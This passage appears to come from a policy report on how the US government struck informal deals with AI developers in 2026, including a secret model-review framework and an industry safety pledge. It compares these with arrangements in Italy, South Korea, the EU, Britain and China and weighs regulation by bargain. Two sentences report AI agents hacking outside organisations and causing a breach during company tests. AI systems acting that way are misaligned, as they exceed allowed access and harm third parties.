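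Meta soon became a regular participant in the administration's discussions with the industry. It was among the companies that met officials in August to go over the new review framework, and in September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the industry's pledge.

### What the August framework contains

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalised the voluntary framework that the June order called for and would discuss it with companies the next day. The official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others attended the meeting and agreed to the arrangement. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the fullest account, reported that the administration did not plan to publish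 the text. Critics from several political camps objected to the secrecy.

Most of what the public knows about the framework therefore comes from unnamed sources. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the policy. The table separates official statements from press reports.

| Detail | Status |
|---|---|
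| The framework is final, and taking part is voluntary | Official: a White House official confirmed it |
| The NSA director decides which models are covered, by criteria that may be classified | Official: the June order says so |
| Only closed models are covered | Reported: by Dahlkamp and colleagues and by Nolan |
| The government can review a model for up to 30 days | Official as a limit in the June order; reported for the framework |
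| Developers submit versions that are close to ready for launch | Reported: by Nolan |
| Submitted models stay in high-security environments, with detailed records of access | Reported: by Nolan |
| Employees have limited access to the models during review | Reported: by Axios, as quoted by Nolan |
| Officials from several parts of the government run the review | Reported: by Nolan |
| "State-of-the-art" and "national-security risk" have no clear definition | Reported: by one person familiar with the briefing, whom Nolan cites |

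A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies that make open-weight models disagree about whether the exemption helps or hurts them.

Press reports describe the 30 days as running up to a model's "release", but under the June order they end when the model is released to trusted partners. If the framework follows the order, the government's review could end long before ordinary customers get the model. If it follows the press reports and the 30 days end at general release, the review could overlap with the trusted partners' early access, as CAISI's testing of GPT-5.6 did.

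An early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, may behave quite differently from the product. A nearly finished model is better to test because it has most of the safeguards that customers will face, but evaluators get it late. If they find a serious problem in the fourth week, the developer must either postpone a planned launch or go ahead with a known flaw.

A late review also misses the months when developers often use a new model themselves before selling it. Nolan notes that earlier proposals for governing AI have overlooked this internal use. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to agents that were evaluating an unreleased model in May. A government review that began 30 days before launch would have come too late to prevent the breach.

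The reported limit on employees' access might restrict companies' internal use of models under review. Nolan quotes Axios as reporting that "employees would be limited from accessing models", and takes this to mean the developer's own staff. On that reading, a company could not freely use its best model while the government examined it, which would hinder firms that rely on their models for programming and research. But the phrase could also refer to government employees, in which case the limit would protect the developer's trade secrets and leave internal use unrestricted. Only the full text could settle which reading is right, and it has not been published.

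Because the thresholds are undefined, developers can't always tell whether the framework covers a model. Suppose a company trains a closed model that is slightly weaker than its competitors' best but unusually good at biology. The model might not count as state of the art, but it might present a national security risk, a term that sounds broader than the advanced cyber capabilities the June order is based on. A cautious developer will probably submit the model anyway, so the vagueness may widen the framework's reach.

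The secrecy also makes it hard to tell which releases since August went through the framework. Unless the developer or an official describes the review, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6, the public cannot know what the government found, or whether it had the model for 30 days, one day or not at all.

### The Joint Commitment

The August framework deals with models before their release. Over the summer, a different danger drew attention when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each admitted that their AI systems had hacked outside organisations, without any misuse by customers, during what the companies thought were controlled tests. Demands for regulation grew, and on 21 September more than 20 countries called for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. The United States did not sign the declaration, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*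 (2026).

Eight days later, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a lunch at the White House. Gold (2026) reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that the idea began with Zuckerberg. He had discussed it with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner the week before. According to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’*, Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gathered support for it. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. The companies therefore wrote much of their own pledge, whereas in June officials had made the demands.

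The document has fewer than 400 words and four substantive points. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes them at length. Each company is to:

- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and that prevent unintended hacking
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to see that problems get fixed
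- engage an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the process and receive reports from both the internal team and the auditor

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the document. Microsoft and Amazon had executives at the lunch but did not sign. Stan calls the same document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

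Trump described the agreement as "morally binding". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that it had no announced enforcement mechanism and considers it a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. The document's last paragraph allows that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Among the signatories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the agreement "a start", and Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

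Musk's joke does not quite fit the text, which calls for an independent auditor rather than a competitor. A different weakness is that the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer's only control on its agents were a log of every outside system they contact, an auditor could truthfully report that the log works perfectly, even if nobody reads it until after a break-in. The audit would still be useful for catching a company that neglects its own controls, but it might miss one whose controls are too weak.

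When CAISI tests a model, a government office learns the results. Under the Joint Commitment, the auditor instead reports to the company's board, and none of the commitment's four points requires the board to share the findings with the government or the public.

### The December deadlines

The September text gave no dates. The administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, set them. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle rapid AI development, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risks in three areas, including the control and accountability of models.

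On 3 December the task force met representatives of the six signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. Semafor reported the resulting deadlines that day, and the White House published them that evening. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

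The last commitment is softer because each company "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Semafor judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). It does in one respect, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor, and missing the date would embarrass a company that had publicly promised to meet it. But the pledges remain voluntary, and Stan points out that no date binds the auditors to finish their work. The sequence is also odd, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have the minimum standards those auditors would check. An early auditor could help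 write better standards, but would then be assessing its own advice.

If the 120 days run from the charter's adoption, they end in mid-February. By then the task force would know whether the companies had met the first deadlines but would probably have few audit results.

The Joint Commitment is a pledge rather than a bargain over a release, because no permission to release a model depends on it. Its four points do not mention government testing, release dates or any restriction that officials would lift in return. It was made while other countries and some American politicians were calling for binding rules. Officials could later treat a broken promise as a reason to examine a company's next model more closely, but the text does not provide for that.

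### The American arrangements compared

Between June and December, the government's approach became more regular but was not written into law. None of the arrangements below has both a fully published text and duties that someone could enforce against the company in court.

| Arrangement | Asked of the company | Given in return | Written? | Published? | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | A better safeguard, early access for testers, reports of misuse | Removal of the licence requirement | Yes, in letters and a company statement | Partly, by Anthropic and the press | Only by reimposing the export control |
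| GPT-5.6 preview, June to July | A limited release, names of customers, testing | A reported go-ahead, which the White House denies giving | OpenAI described it in a blog post | Only OpenAI's account | No |
| Call on Meta, June | A testing agreement | No specific permission | The request concerned a written agreement | The request was public | No |
| August framework | Up to 30 days' access to closed frontier models | A government review, but no formal permit | Yes | No | No |
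| Joint Commitment, September, with December deadlines | Internal controls, a safety team, an external auditor, board oversight | No permission | Yes | Yes | No |

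## What bargains have other governments struck with AI companies?

Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in Italy more than three years before the US Commerce Department acted against Fable 5. It let the chatbot return four weeks later, after OpenAI had changed how it handled personal data. South Korea, the European Union and Britain have since made arrangements with AI companies. Most of these arrangements rest on a statute or a published text, so their terms are easier to examine than those of the American ones.

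### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Ten days later, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. This effectively banned ChatGPT there, because it can't answer users without processing what they type.

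The authority's power to halt processing came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which does not list what a chatbot's developer must do to resume. OpenAI and the authority settled those terms in less than two weeks. OpenAI's top managers met the authority's board by video on 5 April, and over the next two days the company wrote to offer its cooperation and ask for an end to the ban. On 11 April the authority issued a decision with nine conditions, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

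OpenAI had to meet seven of the conditions by 30 April for Italy to lift its ban. It had to explain publicly how it used personal data for training, let people object to that use, and let them correct or erase false statements about themselves. New and returning users in Italy had to state their age. OpenAI also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data. It could instead ask for consent or claim a "legitimate interest", which allows processing without consent if the company's reasons outweigh the individual's rights.

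The deadlines for the other two conditions fell after ChatGPT's likely return to Italy. By 15 May, OpenAI had to run a campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, telling people that it had probably collected their data. By 31 May, it had to submit a plan for proper age checks. The authority announced in *ChatGPT* (Garante privacy, 2023) that its investigation would continue in the meantime.

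ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that ChatGPT became available again in Italy on 28 April. OpenAI had added an opt-out form, a fuller privacy policy and a way to request erasure of personal data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

The investigation ended in November 2024 with a fine of €15 million. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, the authority found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not told people enough about it. The authority also found that OpenAI had never run the information campaign as ordered. The campaign was due after OpenAI returned to the Italian market, and the company had already satisfied the authority on the conditions for returning.

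OpenAI challenged the fine, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled it. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine, so the court held that the Italian regulator should have sent the case to Ireland. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the fine had been the only final GDPR decision of its kind.

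Lawyers disagree about what remains of the case. ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), expects the Irish regulator to take it up. Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), doubt that Ireland has any authority over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If it has none, there may be no regulator that can punish that conduct. When the court's reasons came out in May 2026, the Italian authority could still appeal. The court annulled the penalty, but the changes OpenAI made in April 2023 to get back online have so far stayed in place.

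### South Korea and DeepSeek

South Korea's privacy regulator got a chatbot out of the app stores without issuing an order. The Chinese company DeepSeek launched its app there on 15 January 2025, and the Personal Information Protection Commission sent it questions on 31 January. The commission soon concluded that the app would need a long time to comply with Korean law, so it recommended a pause. DeepSeek agreed, and new downloads stopped on the evening of 15 February, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025). People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The commission explained that a full ban could be controversial before it had established liability, according to The Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance*.

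The commission reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling the users or getting their permission. One of the four, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner ByteDance, had received the full text of people's prompts. DeepSeek had stopped sending it prompts two weeks before the report, and had added age checks and a way to opt out of training. The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts already transferred, find a legal basis for sending data abroad and publish a privacy policy in Korean.

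Under Korean law, such a recommendation does not bind the company at first. If the company accepts it within ten days, the law treats it as an enforceable correction order, and the company must report on its progress within 60 days, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). A company that refuses may face a formal investigation, Lee reported in *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea* (2025). The commission could therefore enforce the recommendation once DeepSeek accepted it, whereas the Commerce Department's settlement with Anthropic was not enforceable in this way.

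Downloads of DeepSeek's app resumed on 28 April, before the commission had finished its checks. An official said the commission had not yet verified that DeepSeek had deleted the transferred prompts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The article described DeepSeek's acceptance of the recommendations as partial. The commission planned at least two follow-up reviews.

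*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) shows that DeepSeek behaved very differently in Europe. The company told Italy's data protection authority that EU law did not apply to it, and the authority banned it on 30 January 2025. The ban was still in force a year later. In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to voluntarily remove its apps from German app stores or make them comply with the law. When DeepSeek did neither, the commissioner reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content, but both companies left them up.

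Christakis and Raj attribute DeepSeek's cooperation in Korea partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement, along with commercial incentives and mechanisms that held the company to account. Those explanations are hard to separate with one company and a handful of regulators. Still, DeepSeek ignored the Berlin request and stayed in the German stores, which is a warning about voluntary arrangements.

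### How informal were the two privacy cases?

Both cases are closer to a commitment made under a statute than to the American bargains. The Italian authority published its conditions, cited the GDPR articles it relied on, and told OpenAI how to appeal. The Korean commission published its findings and could enforce its recommendations once DeepSeek accepted them.

The conditions for returning to the market were set informally. Neither statute listed the changes that would allow a chatbot back on the market, and in both countries officials worked out the list with the company while their inquiries were still open. Another regulator could have asked for more or less.

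The Italian and Korean regulators also had an easier job than officials who worry about cyberattacks. They were enforcing rules about personal data and did not examine whether a model could help someone break into a power station. Checking that a safeguard will resist attacks nobody has invented yet is much harder than checking whether a website has an opt-out form, so the speed of the two settlements is a poor guide to how long checking a safeguard should take.

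### What the EU offered companies that signed its code

The EU's AI Act put duties on developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them until a year later. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, to explain what the duties meant. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, and its signatories promise to assess and reduce risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to report serious incidents.

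In return, the Commission offered to assume good faith during the first year if a signatory had not carried out every commitment straight away, and to help it comply. Signatories could also use the code to show that they were meeting their duties under the Act, which the Commission said would mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that did not sign had the same duties but had to prove compliance another way, and the Commission warned that they might receive more requests for information.

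OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Neither Meta nor xAI lost the right to sell models in Europe, because the Act doesn't require companies to sign the code or get prior approval before releasing a model. Neither risked a fine from the Commission during the first year, so the Commission's promise to be patient with signatories was worth less than it sounded. Signatories mainly gained an easier way to prove compliance once fines became possible.

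The code was a bargain over enforcement, and no company had to sign it to release a model. It was also much more open than the August framework in the United States. Every developer could read the same text before deciding whether to sign, and Meta could publicly explain which parts it objected to.

### British testing without a release permission

The British government has less to offer than the Commission does, because it has no power to approve or block a model. UK AISI also has no legal right to see one. Yet since UK AISI was created in 2023, leading developers have let it test models before release, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

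Developers have reasons to cooperate that are unrelated to permission to release a model. UK AISI can find weaknesses that a company's own staff have missed, and its involvement may reassure customers and other governments. UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 was useful to Anthropic, which was still free to launch the model.

The arrangement shows that a government can get serious technical access to models without controlling their release, provided its testers are good enough to be useful to the company. But the company decides which models to submit and how long testers get, and British officials have no remedy if it withdraws access. In September 2026, a government that did have leverage over a company asked it to stop giving the British testers access.

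### The dispute over who tests first

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. Stan writes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

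A senior administration official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. This is partly reasonable, because if a new model can find unknown flaws in American software, each extra group with access adds some risk until the flaws are fixed. But UK AISI is the testing body of a close ally and had been handling unreleased models for years.

The official also said the request was made "because they're American companies" and called it the policy for every new frontier model. The little that is public about earlier releases does not fit that description well. American and British testers both worked on Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch, and Anthropic's account does not mention either having to wait for the other.

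Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI, and it announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to reach more partners in the US and abroad. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British. OpenAI declined to comment, so its response to the request is unknown.

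News reports differ on what the White House wanted. Politico reported that the British had to wait until the American tests were finished. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), carrying a Reuters story, described a request not to share models with UK AISI before release. The difference may have mattered little. If the Americans used all 30 days of review under the August framework, the British could begin only when the model was about to reach its first outside users, too late for the developer to fix much.

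The White House backed down within three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. The change followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, and covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. Nobody published the original request or its withdrawal, so it is unclear whether the Americans gave up getting access before the British or only agreed to shorten the British wait.

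Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, but most reports call it a request. As with GPT-5.6, the difference may have mattered little. Britain lobbied Washington to get its access back, even though its arrangement was with the companies.

The EU had a similar experience in June. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered it access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations, but the June directive ended that access days later. Chatham House argues that keeping foreign testing institutes away from new models weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. That argument is stronger for pre-deployment testing, where a second team may find a flaw the first one missed, than for giving many foreign organisations a powerful hacking tool at once.

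### China's registration system

Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules exempt systems that the public cannot use. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

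A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 requires a company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers the company samples must be acceptable. The company also samples from a separate set of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. Much of the testing concerns political content, and officials still have discretion over which answers on sensitive subjects are acceptable. Even so, a Chinese developer knows that it needs permission and roughly what the test involves, whereas an American developer in late 2026 had official assurances that it needed no permission but could not read the criteria for review.

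### What recurs across countries

| Arrangement | Source of leverage | What the company gave | What it received | Terms public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | A ban under privacy law | Notices, opt-outs, an age question | Return to the market | Yes |
| South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025 | Possible action under privacy law | A pause in downloads, then corrections | Return to app stores | Mostly |
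| EU code of practice, 2025 | Duties under the AI Act, with fines from 2026 | Commitments on safety, copyright and transparency | Patience and easier proof of compliance | Yes |
| UK AISI testing, since 2023 | None over releases | Early access to models | Expert testing | Partly |
| US request on British testing, September 2026 | Possible American restrictions | A delay in sharing, at least by Anthropic | Nothing specific | No |
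| Chinese registration, since 2023 | A legal ban on unregistered public services | Assessment and registration | Permission to operate | Mostly |

Companies usually conceded the most when they risked losing a market and knew what would happen if they refused. OpenAI offered concessions within days of the Italian ban, while DeepSeek ignored a request that Berlin had little power to enforce. British testing is the exception, and it lasted only until the White House objected.

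Officials also tended to restore access before they had finished checking. ChatGPT returned to Italy while the investigation was still open, DeepSeek's app returned to Korean stores before anyone had confirmed that the prompts were deleted, and Fable 5 went back on sale before Anthropic had fulfilled most of its promises. Restoring access early suits the company and its users, but the regulator must then pursue the remaining terms without much of its leverage.

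The arrangements differ most in how much the public can read. National security alone doesn't seem to explain why the American terms are secret and the Italian ones are not, because the safety chapter of the EU code also deals with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and anyone can download it. A government may have good reason to keep particular test questions and results secret, but the European example suggests it can still publish what it expects companies to do.

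## Why would either side prefer a bargain to a rule?

When an American agency makes a binding rule, it normally publishes a draft, invites public comments, responds to them and then defends the result in court. The process can take years, whereas officials can strike a bargain in days, before they know exactly what a good rule would require. Supporters think this makes bargaining better suited to a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

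### The case for bargaining

If a developer plans to launch a model in two weeks, no agency can write an ordinary rule in time. In *Agency Threats* (2011), the legal scholar Tim Wu defends informal pressure for such situations. He uses "threat" to mean a warning that an agency may act, which officials can give in a letter, a speech or a private meeting. He thinks threats are most useful when an industry is changing rapidly and the facts are unclear, because a law made then may fix a mistake in place for years, while doing nothing lets the industry's habits form without any public say. He finds informal methods much harder to justify in settled industries.

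Bargaining also lets officials learn things only the company knows, such as how often a model's safeguards fail in private tests. The company can let government testers use the model itself without showing it to competitors, whereas in a rulemaking its lawyers choose what to put in a written comment that competitors can usually read.

Officials can change the terms of a bargain as the models change, for example by asking for a different test the next time. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, who noted that six models had recently come out within three months. Chilson was asking whether CAISI could review so many, but the same pace would quickly make a detailed rule out of date.

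Finally, bargaining may help governments learn before they legislate. Hurwitz and Manne (2023) describe regulation as a process of discovery, in which an agency does more than fill in the details of a policy Congress already understands. A year of testing might show which evaluations predict real misuse, and Congress could then require those. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that without an orderly process, a White House facing a serious AI-driven cyberattack would improvise under pressure and probably overreach. Their argument supports a standing voluntary review better than one-off deals, which they consider worse.

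However, legislators can learn only from bargains they know about. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) examines 92 events from 2021 that a US court listed in a case about official pressure on social media companies. Of these, 67 were emails, calls or meetings, and only 23 were public announcements of some kind. The private exchanges became public because somebody sued, and critics still dispute the court's account of them.

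Wu suggests that companies may prefer an informal process to the delays of a formal one. Just Security's explanation is that large AI companies can gain more by influencing how officials use their discretion than they would from comprehensive federal rules, as long as they are confident of their access to those officials.

### Objections to government by threat

One of Wu's examples shows why the idea is controversial. In a 2004 speech, Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told broadband companies to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including customers' freedom to use the applications they chose. The commission had not made these freedoms into rules, but it opened an investigation when it heard that Madison River, a small telephone company, was blocking internet calls. The company soon settled, paying $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

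Wu counts this as a success. Brito (2014), in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, compares it to a protection racket. He points out that courts later found the FCC lacked authority to impose such rules, so the threat may have achieved something the commission had no power to order.

Brito also rejects the choice Wu presents between making law and doing nothing. An agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops or, in urgent cases, use an expedited rulemaking procedure. This is a good answer for most industries, but a workshop would not stop a model from being released next week. An expedited rule might, if a statute gave the agency the necessary power.

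Brito also objects that if officials understand an industry too poorly to write a good rule, they probably understand it too poorly to make a good threat. Wu answers that a mistaken threat does less harm because officials can usually withdraw it. Brito sees no evidence for this and expects officials to defend their mistakes to protect their reputations.

The American AI cases give Wu some support. The Commerce Department withdrew the June directive after 18 days, and the White House reportedly dropped its request about British testing within three weeks. Agencies rarely repeal rules that fast. But withdrawing a threat doesn't undo the damage to customers who lost access in the meantime.

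Wu's defence also holds only while an industry is new and uncertain. Brito doubts that anyone can say when an industry has become stable enough for rules. With AI, officials could plead uncertainty for decades, since each new model may do something unexpected. A more practical test may be whether officials keep facing the same question. For example, the question of how long testers should have before a release came up with GPT-5.6 in June and again in the August framework. Once a question recurs, officials know enough to publish an answer, even if they later revise it.

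### Regulation by deal in the 2008 financial crisis

The American government made policy through deals on a much larger scale during the financial crisis of 2008. Davidoff and Zaring analysed the rescue in *Regulation by Deal*. According to the abstract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Davidoff & Zaring on the government's response to the financial crisis*, a team of mostly investment bankers arranged one deal after another, starting with the fall of the investment bank Bear Stearns. The team used contracts to get around some legal limits and often cared more about closing the next deal than about being consistent. Davidoff and Zaring concluded that it stretched the law but didn't break it.

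*Transactional Administration* (Davidoff Solomon and Zaring, 2018) cites an estimate that the government paid out $623 billion in the 2008 financial rescue and had received about $698 billion by January 2017. It cautions that this may not count as a profit after allowing for the risk that the investments would fail. Some deals also proved very hard to end. The government hurriedly took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, then kept renegotiating the terms while shareholders sued. When the article appeared, it still had no way to end the arrangement.

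Davidoff Solomon and Zaring would let governments make deals freely during a financial crisis, when delay does great harm and no one can predict what remedy will work. As the urgency fades, they want legislation, ordinary procedure and judicial oversight to return. If presidents keep making deals anyway, the two scholars would add waiting periods before a deal takes effect and equal treatment for companies in similar positions. They also advise governments to leave room for revision in crisis deals, because changing them afterwards is harder.

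This reasoning could support the June directive if officials were right that they had only hours to act. It gives much less support to the August framework, which applies to launches that companies plan weeks or months ahead. In 2008 the government was also investing public money, so it had an obvious reason to check what it got in return. Lifting a restriction on a model costs the treasury nothing, so officials may be less careful about what they get in return.

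### How much a company will concede

Economists have studied this kind of exchange in environmental policy, where companies often agree to cut pollution to avoid a law. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, give the basic logic. A company that refuses a deal faces only a chance of a mandatory rule, so it compares the certain cost of the deal with the expected cost of refusing. In the simplest form, it accepts if

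V ≤ p × C

where V is the cost of the voluntary deal, p is the probability of a rule if the company refuses, and C is what the rule would cost it.

Suppose a developer faces a 40% chance of a rule that would cost it 100. (The numbers are invented.) The expected cost of refusing a deal is 40, so the developer would accept any deal that costs up to 40. A risk-averse developer might pay somewhat more.

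The government can gain too. Suppose the rule would prevent harm that officials value at 150. With a 40% chance of passing, its expected benefit is 60. If the developer can choose its own methods, it might provide protection worth 70 at a cost of 30. Compared with waiting to see whether the rule passes, the deal saves the developer 10 and gives the public an extra 10. Using an earlier version of the model, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) found that a deal that benefits both sides always exists when there is only one company, and that a more probable rule generally leads to a deal with more protection.

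But this deal gives the public protection worth 70, while the rule would have provided 150. After subtracting the developer's costs, the rule is still better, with a net benefit of 50 compared with 40 for the deal. A government that was sure it could pass the rule should therefore pass it, and the deal is attractive only because the rule might fail.

The formula also assumes that a deal removes the threat completely. If cooperation only lowers the chance of a rule from 40% to 25%, the deal is worth 15 to the developer, not 40. This matters in the United States because the White House can't promise that Congress won't legislate.

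A company will concede far more if the government has already taken its model off the market. Suppose the developer in the example loses 5 for each day its model is offline and expects a refusal to prolong the shutdown by 12 days. Getting the model back immediately is worth 60. If the deal also removes the threat of the rule, the developer will now accept a cost of up to 100:

V ≤ (p × C) + (daily loss × days saved)

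Officials can demand two and a half times as much as before, although the danger from the model hasn't changed. A new classifier prevents the same amount of misuse whether the developer is losing 5 a day or 50. Officials could use their extra leverage to get a valuable safeguard that the developer would otherwise refuse, or to get a political favour, and the developer would have just as much reason to agree to either.

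The government's leverage also depends on how much money a model makes. Shutting down a popular but fairly harmless model puts more pressure on its developer than shutting down a dangerous one with few customers. Delay can also weaken the government's position, because customers and allies complain more each day. Officials in a hurry to end the dispute may settle for promises that are easy to announce but hard to check.

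### When the threat is weak, arbitrary or shared

If the chance of a rule is only 5%, the developer in the example will accept a cost of no more than 5. It will probably offer what it already does or plans to do. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that officials may use voluntary agreements because political opposition has made a tax impossible. That leaves them with little to offer except modest technical help and good publicity. The White House commitments of 2023 had a similar weakness, since most of the companies already tested their own models.

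Stronger threats have produced agreements elsewhere. Germany's energy sector made voluntary commitments under the threat of a carbon tax, and Norwegian industry did so when it faced a packaging tax. Álvarez Ugarte reviews wider research in which official pressure made companies more likely to adopt voluntary measures. These findings support the theory's prediction about when companies will sign, but signing doesn't show how much a company then changed.

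A threat can also be frightening but too arbitrary to produce much cooperation. If a developer faces a 40% chance of punishment when it refuses and a 35% chance when it cooperates, cooperating lowers its risk by only 5 percentage points. Brito's main case study illustrates this problem. After children swallowed Buckyballs, small magnetic balls sold as a desk toy, the makers changed their warning labels and carried out a voluntary recall with the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. By Brito's account, the commission's threats still drove them out of business. The danger to children was real, and the commission may have been right to want the product gone, but another company watching the case might conclude that it would gain little by cooperating.

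AI developers had similar reasons to doubt informal bargains in 2026. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described an unofficial policy made up of export controls, voluntary testing and procurement guidelines. In July, Axios wrote that the agencies negotiating with developers were sometimes at odds, so a concession that satisfied one agency might not have protected a company from another. By late June, AI executives who had backed Trump's promise of deregulation wanted formal rules and considered the ad hoc controls worse than anything President Biden had proposed, according to a Politico report summarised in The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

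Another problem with threatening a whole industry is that a company can leave its competitors to make the concessions that prevent a rule. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this free-riding with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns a profit of 100. Cutting emissions by 2 units costs a firm 4, but cutting them by 4 units costs it 16, because each further cut is harder. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16 and will tax both firms at 4 per unit if they miss the target. Firms that join the voluntary agreement share the cuts equally.

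| | Firm B joins | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A joins | A earns 96, B earns 96 | A earns 84, B earns 100 |
| Firm A stays out | A earns 100, B earns 84 | Each earns 64 after tax |

A earns more by staying out if B joins, but more by joining if B stays out, because otherwise both pay the tax. So one firm joins and makes the whole cut. This meets the target, but the cuts cost 16 in total, when sharing them would have cost 8. With a stricter target of 12 units, a firm that joins alone earns no more than it would under the tax, so the agreement may fail.

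Free-riding may do more harm among AI companies than among polluters. One firm can make up for another's pollution by cutting more of its own, but if one AI developer doubles its testing, an attacker can still use a competitor's untested model. Officials can reduce free-riding by threatening each company separately, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic, but competitors may then end up with different obligations.

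### What voluntary environmental programmes achieved

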